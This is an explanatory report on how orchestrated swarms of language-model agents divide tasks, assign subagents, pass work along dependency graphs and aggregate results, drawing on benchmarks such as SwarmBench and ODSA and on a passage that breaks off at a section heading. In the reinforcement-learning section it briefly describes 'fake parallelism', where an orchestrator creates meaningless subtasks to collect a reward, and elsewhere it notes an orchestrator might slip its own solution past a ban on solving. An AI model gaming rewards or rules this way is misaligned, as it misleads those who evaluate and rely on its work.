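# How Swarms of Language-Model Agents Are Assigned Work and Reach Joint Decisions

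## What an orchestrated swarm of agents is

An orchestrated swarm is a group of AI agents that work on one task, directed by another agent called the orchestrator. Each agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, running in a loop with access to software tools. The orchestrator divides the task, assigns the parts to other agents (its subagents) and combines what they return. Swarms search the web, read large collections of documents, write software and look for the causes of technical failures. Some also make joint decisions, in which several agents answer the same question and settle on an answer by vote or negotiation. People use the word "swarm" for both dividing work and deciding jointly, though these are different activities.

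### The agent loop

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in a program called a harness, which carries out the actions the model requests and feeds the results back to it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this loop in three steps: the agent plans how to make progress, acts through a tool, and observes the outcome, then starts again. The report uses these verbs as shorthand, without implying understanding or intent. An agent "plans" in the sense that it produces output we would call planning if a person had produced it.

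*How the agent loop works*, by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives a small example. A user asks for a fix to some failing software tests. In the first turn, the model requests a command that runs the tests, and the harness returns three failures. In the second, it reads the two relevant files. In the third, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. In the fourth, it writes a reply without requesting a tool, which ends the loop. Developers can also cap the number of turns or the money spent; a cap of two turns would have stopped this agent before it changed anything. The design goes back to ReAct, a method that Shunyu Yao and colleagues published in 2023. As Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *SemaClaw*, it lets the model change its next step after a surprising observation, which is impossible when the model must do all its reasoning before it acts.

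At each step an agent works from its context, which is the text available to it, including its instructions, the conversation so far, the files it has opened and the output of its tools. Engineers measure context in tokens, which are short units of text, often a word or part of one, and providers usually charge by the token. Context is limited, and every turn adds to it. When it is nearly full, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, replaces the history with a summary, and Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may be lost. Zhu and colleagues consider this a serious weakness because nothing signals the loss and later steps build on the faulty summary.

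This limit is one of the main reasons to use more than one agent. A subagent has its own context, so it can read a very long log file and send back a paragraph, and only that paragraph takes up room in the orchestrator's context. The system as a whole still uses more tokens. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) reports that Anthropic's research product used 3.75 times as many tokens with several agents as with one, and 15 times as many as an ordinary chat.

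### Orchestrators and subagents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-agent from multi-agent systems by the number of loops. A single-agent system has one loop, controlled by one running model, so an agent that uses twenty tools and checks its own work is still one agent. A multi-agent system has at least two loops, and what one agent does can depend on another, through a message or a file that both can edit. Even five copies of one model with identical instructions are five agents, because each has its own context and may act differently.

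An orchestrator directs other agents by using tools. OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide to this feature in the GPT-5.6 models, lists six actions: create a subagent with a first task, send it a message, give it more work, wait for updates, interrupt it, and list the existing agents. Subagents can create more subagents, so the team may grow into a tree. All the agents use the same model and have the same tools. Other systems let the orchestrator decide more. In the *SwarmBench* test framework (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator chooses a role, a model, a set of tools and a starting context for each subagent.

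When the subagents finish, someone or something has to combine their outputs into one result. This step, called aggregation, can be as simple as pasting reports together, or it can require judging which of two conflicting reports to believe.

### One failure, three ways to investigate it

Suppose a company releases a new version of its payment service at 14:00, and by 14:20 one card payment in three is failing. The company is the principal, the party the agents act for. It needs to find the cause and decide whether to go back to the old version. Withdrawing the release should stop the failures if the release caused them, but if the cause is a fault at the bank that processes the cards, withdrawing the release won't help and will undo any fixes it contained.

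There are three kinds of evidence. Logs are the messages that programs write as they run. Metrics are measurements over time, such as the error rate or the number of open database connections. Traces record the path of a single payment through the company's systems. Gao and colleagues built one of their eight tests from the same three kinds of evidence. Of the ten models they tried as the orchestrator, the best, GPT-5.4, scored only 10 out of 100, and two scored zero. Those scores probably understate what a current swarm could do, because the subagents ran on small, cheap models, the orchestrator could not use tools itself, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.

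In a **chain**, the orchestrator gives the first agent the logs, and that agent reports that payments began to time out at 14:03 while waiting for the database. A second agent uses this report to form the hypothesis that the new version opens a database connection for every payment and never closes it. A third tests the hypothesis on a copy of the service, and a fourth writes a fix. This is sequential delegation, and each transfer of the task, with a summary of its status, is a handoff. Each agent must wait for the previous one to finish, so the elapsed time is the sum of the four agents' times. A chain like this may not need four agents. OpenAI's *Multi-agent* page for GPT-6 Astra advises developers to keep dependent steps inside the main agent and to save subagents for independent work, such as "investigating different causes of a failure".

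In **parallel division**, the orchestrator gives the logs to one agent, the metrics to another and the traces to a third, and all three work at once. The first finds the timeouts, the second finds that open connections have climbed steadily since 14:01, and the third finds that every failed payment stopped at the same database call. The orchestrator combines the findings, concludes that the release is leaking connections, and withdraws it. The elapsed time is the slowest agent's time plus the orchestrator's.

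The orchestrator alone decided whether to withdraw the release, with help from three subagents. Each subagent answered a different question and none gave a view on the withdrawal, so they could not have outvoted the orchestrator. Adding more subagents in the same role would not make the decision collective.

**As collective delegation.** The orchestrator gives five agents the same question and access to all the evidence. Each makes a diagnosis without seeing the others'. Three blame the release and vote to withdraw it. One blames the bank, one blames a network fault, and both vote to leave the release in place. A decision rule turns these judgements into a group decision. With these votes, the company withdraws the release under majority rule but leaves it running if withdrawal requires unanimity. The company saves no time over using a single agent, and it pays for five readings of the same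 evidence. It hopes to protect itself against one agent's mistake, which works only if the five do not all make the same one.

These distinctions are somewhat less clear in real products. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, suggests having subagents review a product launch in the roles of investor, product manager and head of customer support. *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* presents this as a structural defence against groupthink but reports no measurements. The reviewers all judge the same plan, but unless a rule binds the orchestrator to their verdicts, it can ignore them, and the arrangement is closer to consultation than to a joint decision. The patterns are also easy to combine. For example, an orchestrator could have three agents gather the evidence on the payment failure and then put the question of withdrawal to five others.

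### Who can send messages to whom

Researchers also sort teams by which agents communicate with each other. Kim and colleagues compare a single agent with four team structures. The last column of the table gives the overhead they measured, which is the extra turns each team took as a percentage of the turns the single agent needed.

| Structure | Who can send messages to whom | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
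| Independent | Each agent sends its result to an aggregator; agents cannot reach each other | 58% |
| Centralised | The orchestrator and each subagent exchange messages; subagents cannot reach each other | 285% |
| Decentralised | Every agent can message every other; there is no orchestrator | 263% |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each subagent exchange messages, and some subagents can also message each other | 515% |

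An orchestrator with *n* subagents has *n* channels, while a decentralised team of *n* agents has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible channels, which is 10 for five agents and 4,950 for a hundred. Repeated rounds of exchange also add model calls. If each of *n* agents takes up to *k* turns, an independent team makes roughly *nk* calls. A centralised team repeats those calls in each of the *r* rounds in which the orchestrator reviews results and assigns more work, so its calls grow as *rnk*. A decentralised team repeats them in each round of debate. With five agents, ten turns and three rounds, either of these teams makes about 150 calls, compared with 50 for the independent team. Which structure performs best depends heavily on the task.

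The structure determines which agents can communicate, not which question each one gets, so the structures don't match the three patterns one to one. The parallel investigation of the payment failure has a centralised structure. The agents making the five separate diagnoses have the same channels as an independent team, plus a rule for counting votes. Kim and colleagues' aggregator only joins the answers end to end, without comparing or counting them, so we can learn little about voting from their results for independent teams. A chain in which each agent hands its work directly to the next fits none of the four structures.

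Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a working hybrid team. A lead agent creates tasks, and its teammates claim them from a shared list and write to each other directly. One recommended use is debugging with competing hypotheses. In the payment case, the agent that suspects the database could ask the agent reading the traces whether the failed payments ever reached the database, without going through the lead. The feature is experimental and off by default.

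### Two meanings of "swarm", and a short history

In the older sense of the word, which comes from the study of insects and later of simple robots, a swarm has no leader. Many similar members follow local rules, and order emerges from their interaction. Gao and colleagues define the newer sense by three properties: a single orchestrator plans, coordinates and writes the final synthesis; it creates the subagents during the run, with whatever roles the task requires; and several subagents can work at the same time. A decentralised team is therefore a swarm only in the older sense. This report uses "swarm" in the newer sense except where it refers to peers.

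The problem is much older than language models. Around 1980, researchers in what they called distributed problem solving connected programs that each held part of the data or skill a task required. In Reid G. Smith's contract net protocol of 1980, one program announced a task, others bid for it, and the first awarded the contract. These programs could exchange messages only in formats their designers had fixed in advance. Language models can pass work along in ordinary prose, and in 2023 and 2024 developers built frameworks that use this ability, including AutoGen and MetaGPT. People still designed the teams. MetaGPT, for instance, gave its agents the roles of staff at a software company, with a product manager, an architect and engineers who followed a set procedure. Fixed roles make a system easier to control and analyse, as Gao and colleagues note, but a team that suits one task may not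 suit the next. In August 2025, Epoch AI observed that the instructions for Anthropic's research product still specified the subagents' roles and how many to create, and predicted that models would soon learn to make those choices themselves.

That happened within months. On 27 January 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, whose orchestrator could run up to 100 subagents without predefined roles. The limit rose to 300 in April, according to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*. The orchestrator learned to create and direct subagents by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward for good results), though *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the full method is not public. In late May Anthropic released a feature in which Claude instead writes a script that runs tens to hundreds of subagents, according to Anthropic's *Introducing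 dynamic workflows in Claude Code*. By August OpenAI's *The builder’s guide to GPT‑5.6* (2026) described GPT-5.6 as a model trained to coordinate several agents. But few of the companies that Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had deliberately connected their agents into teams. The main exception was programming, where commercial coding agents already created workers to handle parts of a task in parallel.

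## How an orchestrator divides a task and assigns the parts

An orchestrator has to design its team while the task is under way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* lists five decisions it must make: when to create a subagent, which agent to give work to, how to communicate, how to combine the results, and when to stop.

### The decisions in order

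An orchestrator must first decide whether another agent would help. Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, offer a test for a simple case in which questions arrive one at a time and the orchestrator picks one agent to answer each. They divide the accuracy of the best possible assignment by the accuracy of a random one. Suppose one agent diagnoses database faults correctly 90% of the time and network faults 50% of the time, and another has the opposite strengths. If both faults are equally common, perfect assignment gives 90% accuracy and random assignment gives 70%, a ratio of about 1.3. If the agents are equally good at everything, the ratio is 1 and choosing between them doesn't improve accuracy. Teams of identical agents can still save time by reading different files at once, and each agent brings its own context.

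If the orchestrator does create a subagent, it has to configure it. Gao and colleagues write the configuration of subagent *i* as φᵢ = (*rᵢ*, *mᵢ*, *τᵢ*, *cᵢ*), where *r* is the role, *m* the model, *τ* the set of tools and *c* the context, including the instructions for the subtask. For the parallel investigation of the payment failure, an orchestrator might fill in the four fields like this:

| Field | Log agent | Metrics agent | Trace agent |
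|---|---|---|---|
| Role (*r*) | Find the first error after 14:00 and what came just before it | List every measurement that changed between 13:30 and 14:20 | Find the step at which failed payments stop |
| Model (*m*) | Cheap model that can take in long files | Cheap model | Stronger, more expensive model |
| Tools (*τ*) | Log search | Read-only access to the metrics | Read-only access to traces and source code |
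| Context (*c*) | Time of the release; names of the payment programs | Time of the release; normal error rate | Time of the release; identifiers of 50 failed payments |

Only the orchestrator has the tool for withdrawing the release, because an agent that has read only the logs has too little information to make that decision well.

Here the division follows the types of evidence, but it can also follow a list of items. Moonshot AI describes a request for the top three creators in each of 100 niche areas of YouTube. Its orchestrator first researched and defined the areas, then created 100 subagents to search them. So the orchestrator may have to do some of the work before it knows what the parts are. It also has to put the parts in order when one depends on the result of another.

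To choose a model, Bhatt and colleagues propose scoring each agent by multiplying its estimated accuracy on the current type of question by its average accuracy over all types, then dividing by its cost. They update the estimates after each answer, so the orchestrator learns which agents are good at which types of question. An agent that is right 90% of the time on everything and costs 10 cents scores 0.9 × 0.9 ÷ 10 = 0.081. One that is right 60% of the time and costs 2 cents scores 0.6 × 0.6 ÷ 2 = 0.18, so the rule picks the less accurate agent. That may be sensible for sorting support emails, but when a third of card payments are failing, saving eight cents doesn't justify the lower accuracy. In their simulations, too, a cheap but weak agent can eliminate the benefit of orchestration. They also allow hard constraints that exclude an agent whatever its score, such as one that reserves high-risk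 decisions for humans.

The context field is easy to get wrong because the orchestrator knows things the subagent doesn't. "Check the logs" is a clear instruction to an agent that has followed the incident from the start, but a new subagent doesn't know when the failures began or which programs handle payments. Gao and colleagues had a language model grade orchestrators' assignments, and the grader's instructions list typical faults: vague roles such as "help me think", subtasks too broad for one subagent, and subagents with overlapping responsibilities.

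Once the subagents are running, the orchestrator has to decide how long to wait and what to do with their reports. If the metrics agent finishes in two minutes and the trace agent needs nine, the orchestrator could act on the metrics alone, at some risk, rather than wait while payments continue to fail. If two reports conflict, it can send one of the agents back with a narrower question.

Deciding when to stop is the least developed of these skills. The survey of orchestration traces, which covered work up to 4 May 2026, found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to do this. Developers often limit steps, time or money instead.

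### Assigning, claiming and bidding

So far the orchestrator has chosen who does what. Agents can also choose for themselves by claiming tasks from a shared list, or the orchestrator and agents can decide together through bidding. The classic design for bidding is the contract net. Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, calls the program that has a task the manager and the one that carries it out the contractor. These roles are temporary, and a contractor can split its task and become the manager of the pieces.

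Smith's main example is a network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic. In the payment case, the three steps would go as follows:

1. **Announce.** The manager broadcasts a short description of the task, such as "trace 50 failed payments". It adds the conditions a bidder must meet (access to the trace store), the information a bid should contain (traces read per minute, current workload) and a deadline.
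2. **Bid.** Each agent that receives the announcement checks whether it is eligible and ranks the task against others on offer. When it is free, it bids on the one it ranks highest, giving only the information the manager asked for.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids as they arrive. It can award the contract as soon as one is good enough, without waiting for the deadline. The award contains whatever the contractor needs to begin.

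Managers and workers may use different criteria to choose each other. In Smith's sensor network, a manager selects sensors of various types spread across its area, while each sensor favors the nearest manager because communication is easier. An orchestrator that assigned the work alone would need both sets of criteria in advance.

Much of the paper deals with what can go wrong. Bids are binding and an agent may have several outstanding, so it can win two contracts at once and have to queue one. Smith accepted this because letting agents refuse awards would require at least one more message for every contract. If nobody bids, the manager can ask agents to reply immediately, saying whether they are busy, ineligible or giving other work priority. It can then wait, relax the conditions or do the task itself. When the network is overloaded, idle agents can instead advertise themselves to managers.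 If the manager already knows the right agent, it can award the contract directly without bidding, as most orchestrators described here do.

| Method | Who makes the match | What it requires | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | The orchestrator | Knowledge of what each agent can do and whether it is free | The orchestrator can become a bottleneck |
| Claiming | The agent that takes the task | A shared list that prevents two agents from taking the same item | Agents may take tasks that others would do better |
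| Bidding | Both sides | Honest and comparable bids | Extra messages and delay for every task |

The last row of the table is a bigger problem with language models than it was in 1980. Smith's sensors bid with their position and type, which are facts about the hardware. A language model asked how well it can read traces would give a plausible answer, but the manager would need other evidence before relying on it. Each bid would also require a model to read the announcement and write a reply, so ten bids for a two-minute task could use more computation than the task itself. Claiming uses much less computation and works well when the agents are interchangeable.

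### A thousand agents and one theorem

Anthropic tried a mixture of assignment and claiming in a team of 1,000 agents. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how the agents, running an early version of that model, wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995, in 129 pages written for specialists. A formal proof must spell out every step in a language a computer can check, in this case Lean.

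One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. Anthropic's researchers told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead and to ask if a task was unclear. The researchers gave no other advice on how to organise the team. All the agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. The researchers chose an ordinary SQL database partly because it can handle simultaneous writes from 1,000 agents. Each agent worked on its own small virtual machine. When the researchers had put 100 agents on one machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran short.

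The team started with a list of 60 statements, the theorem itself and 59 milestones on the way to it, so people had already divided the task at the top level. It also had the definitions used in those statements, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that Anthropic's agents had proved in an earlier formalisation. An orchestrator can stop too early as well as too late, and during the run the harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining, each with encouragement to keep going.

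The earlier formalisation, published in September 2026, had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. Prove2Me, a platform built by researchers at Columbia University and their collaborators, solved that problem. It kept a graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement further or look up which unproved statements were ready to work on. According to Anthropic, the platform also stored a description of each statement in ordinary language, so that agents could search for results they might reuse. According to DAPLab (2026), the Columbia lab behind the platform, the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines of Lean.

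In November the agents had no Prove2Me and no researcher directing them. They used roughly two billion output tokens, a third as many as the earlier project that had used Prove2Me, and their proof was a seventh as long. The experiment shows that a lead, a database and a list of milestones can be enough for a team of this size. But the model was newer, the team was many times larger, and 47 of the lemmas came from the earlier project, so the result doesn't establish that a good enough model makes special coordination tools unnecessary. We also can't tell how much each change contributed, or how the team would have done without the lemmas.

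When the task is mathematics in Lean, the orchestrator also never has to judge which of two helpers to believe, because the computer accepts or rejects each proof. An orchestrator investigating a payment failure has no such checker and has to make that judgment itself.

### How well models orchestrate

SwarmBench, which Gao and colleagues published in August 2026, tests orchestrators on eight tasks with 50 samples each. Three of the tasks mainly test division: downloading the right files from a simulated website full of near-duplicates, answering questions about sets of more than 24 documents, and solving hard competition mathematics problems. Three mainly test delegation: reviewing a scientific paper from several perspectives, finding the cause of a software failure, and completing a treasure hunt. The other two, writing a long survey article and filling in a table from web searches, mainly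 test aggregation.

The treasure hunt shows how delegation can go wrong. The orchestrator stays at a base on a mostly hidden 9-by-9 map. It can create fast scouts, which can collect keys and open chests, and slow carriers, which can bring opened chests back to the base. Only chests that reach the base count, so a team of scouts alone would score zero no matter how much it explored. The best orchestrator, GPT-5.4, delivered about a tenth of the available treasure.

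Gao and colleagues give the orchestrator no tools, hide part of the task from it, and forbid it to answer the task itself. It picks one of six small models for each subagent after reading short descriptions compiled from public information. The table shows three of the ten orchestrators they tested, along with Claude Haiku 4.5 working alone. Scores are out of 100, but each task has its own scoring method, so scores can be compared only within a row.

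| Task | GPT-5.4 directing | Claude Sonnet 4.6 directing | Claude Haiku 4.5 directing | Claude Haiku 4.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 83.0 | 60.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 |
| File downloads | 87.8 | 61.5 | 34.3 | 40.1 |
| Questions on many documents | 48.8 | 46.9 | 40.4 | 16.1 |
| Paper review | 77.2 | 81.4 | 78.2 | 65.4 |
| Cause of a software failure | 10.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Treasure hunt | 10.3 | 2.4 | 6.0 | 0.5 |
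| Survey article | 48.2 | 58.7 | 40.5 | 26.2 |
| Table from web searches | 38.7 | 31.7 | 19.1 | 7.0 |
| Average | 50.5 | 43.5 | 33.1 | 23.8 |

The choice of orchestrator clearly matters. All ten had the same subagents available, yet their averages ran from 25.2 to 50.5.

The scores do not show that swarms beat strong single agents. The six single agents that Gao and colleagues tested are the small models from the subagent pool, and most are much weaker than the leading orchestrators. They did not test GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, so we don't know whether either does better with a swarm. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested both alone and as an orchestrator. It scored higher as an orchestrator on six tasks and lower on two, file downloads and software failures. The gap on software failures is too small to mean much with 50 samples. The gap on downloads, almost six points, is probably real,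 since Haiku's score there as an orchestrator varied by only about one point across five runs. The comparison somewhat favors Haiku as an orchestrator, because in that role it could hand work to five other models and it spent more. However, on three of the four tasks where Gao and colleagues gave Haiku the same budget alone, the swarm still scored higher.

The orchestrator may also help solve the problem despite the ban on answering. On mathematics, the six small models scored between 10 and 32 on their own, but reached 83 under GPT-5.4. Some of that gain may come from dividing the task well. But mathematics is also the task in which the orchestrator sees most of the problem, and nothing obvious prevents it from working out a method and writing it into the assignment. If it does, the score would partly measure GPT-5.4's own mathematical ability.

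Gao and colleagues also had a language model read the orchestrators' actions and grade division, delegation and aggregation separately from 0 to 100. Aggregation scored lowest, especially for the weaker models and on the two tasks designed to test it. The typical faults described in the grading instructions are waiting for reports and then ignoring them, or trusting one helper when another's evidence contradicts it. A human annotator graded a sample of the same runs, and the two sets of grades correlated at about 0.7 to 0.8. This is reasonable evidence that the model can tell better aggregation from worse, but weaker evidence that aggregation is worse than division, because taking 20 points off every aggregation score would not change the correlation. I expect the finding to hold up, but it depends on the grader being equally strict about all three skills.

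Running more agents at once did not reliably save more time. The gain is the total time of all model and tool calls divided by the elapsed time. If three subagents take four, five and six minutes in parallel and the orchestrator then needs one minute, 16 minutes of work take seven, a gain of about 2.3. Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, but Gemini 3 Flash, with a moderate number, had the largest gain. Higher spending went with better scores in mathematics and downloads but not in most of the other tasks. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) describes a similar result at Cursor, a company that makes programming tools. Cursor's older and newer swarms each built the database program SQLite from scratch, and the better-coordinated one reached similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

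Orchestrators can improve without retraining. In SwarmExp, Gao and colleagues had a model summarise earlier runs into three kinds of notes: general workflows, small practical tips, and "model cards" recording how each subagent model had performed. With these notes in its context, GPT-5.4 rose from 10.0 to 16.4 on software failures and from 48.2 to 54.7 on survey articles. Removing the model cards lowered scores the most, by an average of 2.5 points. That suggests a record of past work is useful even when the orchestrator can read a public description of each model, and it is a reason to be wary of bids in which agents describe themselves. The notes don't always carry over to other work. Haiku's score on web tables fell from 19.1 to 11.4 when it had notes from the document questions.

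### Directing without solving

In *ODSA* (Orchestrated Discovery and Self-Aggregation), Meng and Zhang (2026) also separate directing from solving, but their orchestrator never divides the task. It gives the whole problem to one worker after another, or to several at once, and decides how many attempts to make, which to compare and when to stop. Only the orchestrator has a record of what has happened so far. Each worker is a fresh call to the same model and receives the problem and the material for its own action.

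The orchestrator has three actions. *Discover* asks a worker to solve the problem by an approach the orchestrator names, such as "start from the number of open connections" in the payment case. *Compare* gives a worker several earlier solutions and asks for the best answer it can produce, which may be a new one. *Accept* proposes a solution as final and sends it to a verifier, which tries to refute it. The run ends if the verifier finds no fault. Otherwise, the verifier adds its own answer to the candidates and the run continues.

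This gives ODSA an explicit stopping rule. The orchestrator can call workers 20 times, after which it can only accept. If the verifier disagrees, the orchestrator gets all 20 calls back. A verifier that always objected could keep the run going forever, so Meng and Zhang allow only five acceptances, and the fifth is final without a check.

Meng and Zhang tested ODSA with three models on 50 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, and on 50 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The table compares ODSA with a single call and with a simpler method called generative self-aggregation, in which the model answers the question several times independently, then reads all the attempts and writes a new answer in one further call. They set the number of attempts so that the simpler method cost about the same as ODSA.

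| Test and model | Single call | Self-aggregation | ODSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemma 4 31B | 42.7% | 60.7% | 60.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-OSS-120B | 45.3% | 52.7% | 50.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0% | 69.3% | 75.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, Gemma 4 31B | 81.3% | 90.0% | 95.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-120B | 86.7% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.3% |

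ODSA beat the single call every time, by 9.0 points on average, at 9 to 22 times the cost. Self-aggregation, which has no orchestrator, gained 7.4 points. The 1.6-point difference is less than one question out of 50. So most of the improvement seems to come from making several attempts and having a model read them together, and there is little evidence that having an orchestrator decide the schedule helps.

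Meng and Zhang also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the instruction to try a particular approach, accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam stayed the same for Gemma, fell by 3.3 points for DeepSeek and rose by 7.3 for GPT-OSS. That instruction, the closest ODSA comes to assigning a role, had no consistent benefit. Removing the verifier lowered two models' scores slightly but raised Gemma's, at about half the cost. Most of these differences are within the variation between runs.

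ODSA seems strongest at picking out a correct answer from its candidates. When at least one candidate was correct, it returned a correct answer about 81% of the time with each model, compared with 46% to 80% for the alternatives. It still failed on nearly one in five of the questions that a worker had already solved, which fits Gao and colleagues' finding about aggregation.

"Never solves" is slightly too strong here too. Meng and Zhang forbid the orchestrator to hint at answers to exam questions, but for programming problems they tell it to pass on any insight about how to solve the problem as an instruction to a worker.

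### How models learn to orchestrate

The orchestrators in SwarmBench and ODSA follow written instructions. A company that trains its own models can also train an orchestrator with reinforcement learning. Rewarding only a correct final answer teaches the orchestrator little about how to run a team, because handing everything to one subagent may earn the same reward as dividing the work well.

Moonshot AI addresses this with a method called Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning. Kimi's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]* says the method rewards the quality of the final result, real parallel work, and the completion of subtasks. These rewards are meant to prevent two failures. In "serial collapse", the orchestrator gives all the work to one subagent. In "fake parallelism", it creates meaningless subtasks to collect the reward for working in parallel. In the payment case, that could mean ten agents each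 reading one line of the log. Rewarding completed subtasks wouldn't prevent this by itself, because reading one line is easy, so the quality of the final result has to be rewarded too.

Moonshot AI also counts "critical steps", the steps that determine how long the run takes. When subagents work in parallel, only the slowest one adds to the count. If the log, metrics and trace agents take 10, 12 and 20 steps, they add 20 critical steps, and only splitting the trace agent's work would reduce that number.

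The harder problem is working out how much credit each agent deserves for the swarm's result. Suppose the swarm correctly blames the release, but the metrics agent misread its graph and the orchestrator ignored its report. If every agent receives the same reward, training reinforces the misreading too. Moonshot AI's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes a simple way to avoid this, which is to use frozen copies of a model as subagents and train only the orchestrator. Training treats what the subagents do as part of the environment, like the output of a tool, so they don't need to be assigned credit. The drawback is that the subagents don't learn to write better reports, and the orchestrator may learn habits that suit those particular subagents.

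Other researchers try to divide the credit more finely. The survey of orchestration traces distinguishes eight units that can receive credit, from a single token up to the whole team. Of the 84 works in its collection, 23 assign credit or a similar signal to agents and 8 to the orchestrator. Only 2 do so for individual messages, and one of those estimates how the outcome would have changed without a given message. Such an estimate would be the most useful thing to have for the misread graph, but it takes a lot of computation, because in principle it means rerunning the rest of the investigation without the message.

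According to the survey, the limit on coordinated steps in Moonshot AI's swarms rose from 1,500 in K2.5 to 4,000 in K2.6. Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* adds that the K2.6 orchestrator oversees only 15 steps while its subagents carry out the 4,000, so each of its decisions can lead to a lot of work. The successor, Kimi K3, has 2.78 trillion parameters, according to *Deconstructing the Kimi K3 Report* (2026). Moonshot AI's help page for the K3 swarm lists the same training method and the same limits on subagents and steps. According to the page, the swarm needs 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than a single agent in large searches. This should shorten the wait but not lower the bill, because the company still pays for the steps that run in parallel.

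It is less clear how well this training carries over to other settings. In SwarmBench, Kimi K2.5 worked with unfamiliar subagents in another team's harness. It came second in the software failures and the treasure hunt, but ninth of the ten orchestrators on average.

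## Passing work from one agent to the next

Moonshot AI counts "critical steps" because some parts of a task can't start until others have finished. In most real tasks, only some of the parts have to be done in order. Given the dependencies between parts, an orchestrator can work out how much time extra agents would save.

### The dependency graph and its longest path

A dependency graph has a point for each subtask and an arrow from it to every subtask that needs its result. For the payment failure, with invented times, the subtasks might be:

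| Subtask | Minutes | Needs the result of |
|---|---|---|
| Read the logs | 5 | nothing |
| Read the metrics | 2 | nothing |
| Read the traces | 9 | nothing |
| Look for reported faults at the bank | 4 | nothing |
| Form a hypothesis | 3 | logs, metrics and traces |
| Test it on a copy of the service | 8 | hypothesis |
| Decide whether to withdraw the release | 1 | test and bank check |

In sequential delegation, agents complete the subtasks in this graph one at a time, in any order that puts each subtask after the ones it depends on. This takes 32 minutes, the sum of the seven subtask times. *EffGen* (2026), which presents a framework for agents built on small models, also counts the time agents spend passing results to each other.

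The longest path runs from the traces through the hypothesis and the test to the decision, and takes 9 + 3 + 8 + 1 = 21 minutes. Adding agents cannot shorten this time, because each subtask on the path has to wait for the previous one. Two agents are enough to finish in 21 minutes if one follows the longest path while the other reads the logs and metrics and checks the bank.

In general, if the subtasks take *W* minutes in total and the longest path takes *L*, then *n* agents need at least *L* minutes and at least *W*/*n* minutes. The speed-up therefore cannot exceed *W*/*L*, which is about 1.5 here. To go faster than that, the orchestrator has to shorten the longest path. If three agents share the traces and finish in three minutes, the longest path starts with the logs and takes 17 minutes, so splitting the traces further would not save time. The company could also withdraw the release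 first and investigate afterwards. Recovery would then not have to wait for the diagnosis, but the company might undo good fixes for nothing.

In *SemaClaw*, Zhu and colleagues have a model write the graph and an ordinary scheduling program run it. The program starts each subtask when its inputs are ready, and a failure affects only one part of the graph. But the program can't detect a dependency that the model left out. If the graph has no arrow from the traces to the hypothesis, the hypothesis agent will start without the traces.

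### Choosing between a chain and parallel work

In *The Orchestrator Bottleneck*, an ICML workshop paper, Paul and Nandy (2026) treat the choice among three strategies for assigning work as an optimisation problem. They derive thresholds for when each strategy has the lowest combined cost and delay, based on the depth of the dependency graph, the agents' relative costs and how much of the work can run in parallel. Sequential delegation is best when subtasks depend heavily on each other's results. Parallel assignment is best when the graph is shallow and many subtasks are independent. Hierarchical assignment, in which sub-orchestrators each manage a cluster of subtasks, is best when most dependencies fall within clusters.

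Their program, OrchestRAte, analyses the graph of each request and picks a strategy. They compared it with a system that always ran the subtasks in sequence:

| Workflow | Structure | Cost saving | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document processing | Mostly parallel | 33% | −0.6 points |
| Compliance review | Mostly sequential | 28% | −0.3 points |
| Incident triage | Highly parallel | 42% | −0.1 points |

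A fixed sequence is a weak baseline for the two parallel workflows. Anyone who looked at incident triage would run it in parallel from the start, and *The Orchestrator Bottleneck* reports that a system that always works in parallel is still the fastest on highly parallel tasks, because it skips the selection step. The savings therefore don't show that choosing a strategy for each request is better than choosing a sensible one in advance, or that either is better than using a single agent.

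The 28% saving on compliance review is also surprising, since a sequence should already be close to the best choice there. Running subtasks at the same time doesn't in itself reduce the number of tokens they use, so part of the saving may come from removing another inefficiency in the baseline, such as agents reading earlier results they don't need. Paul and Nandy also find that hierarchical assignment loses its advantage once coordination uses more than about 15% of the tokens. This threshold is a useful warning sign, but three workflows are too few to make it a general rule.

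### Who holds the state of the work

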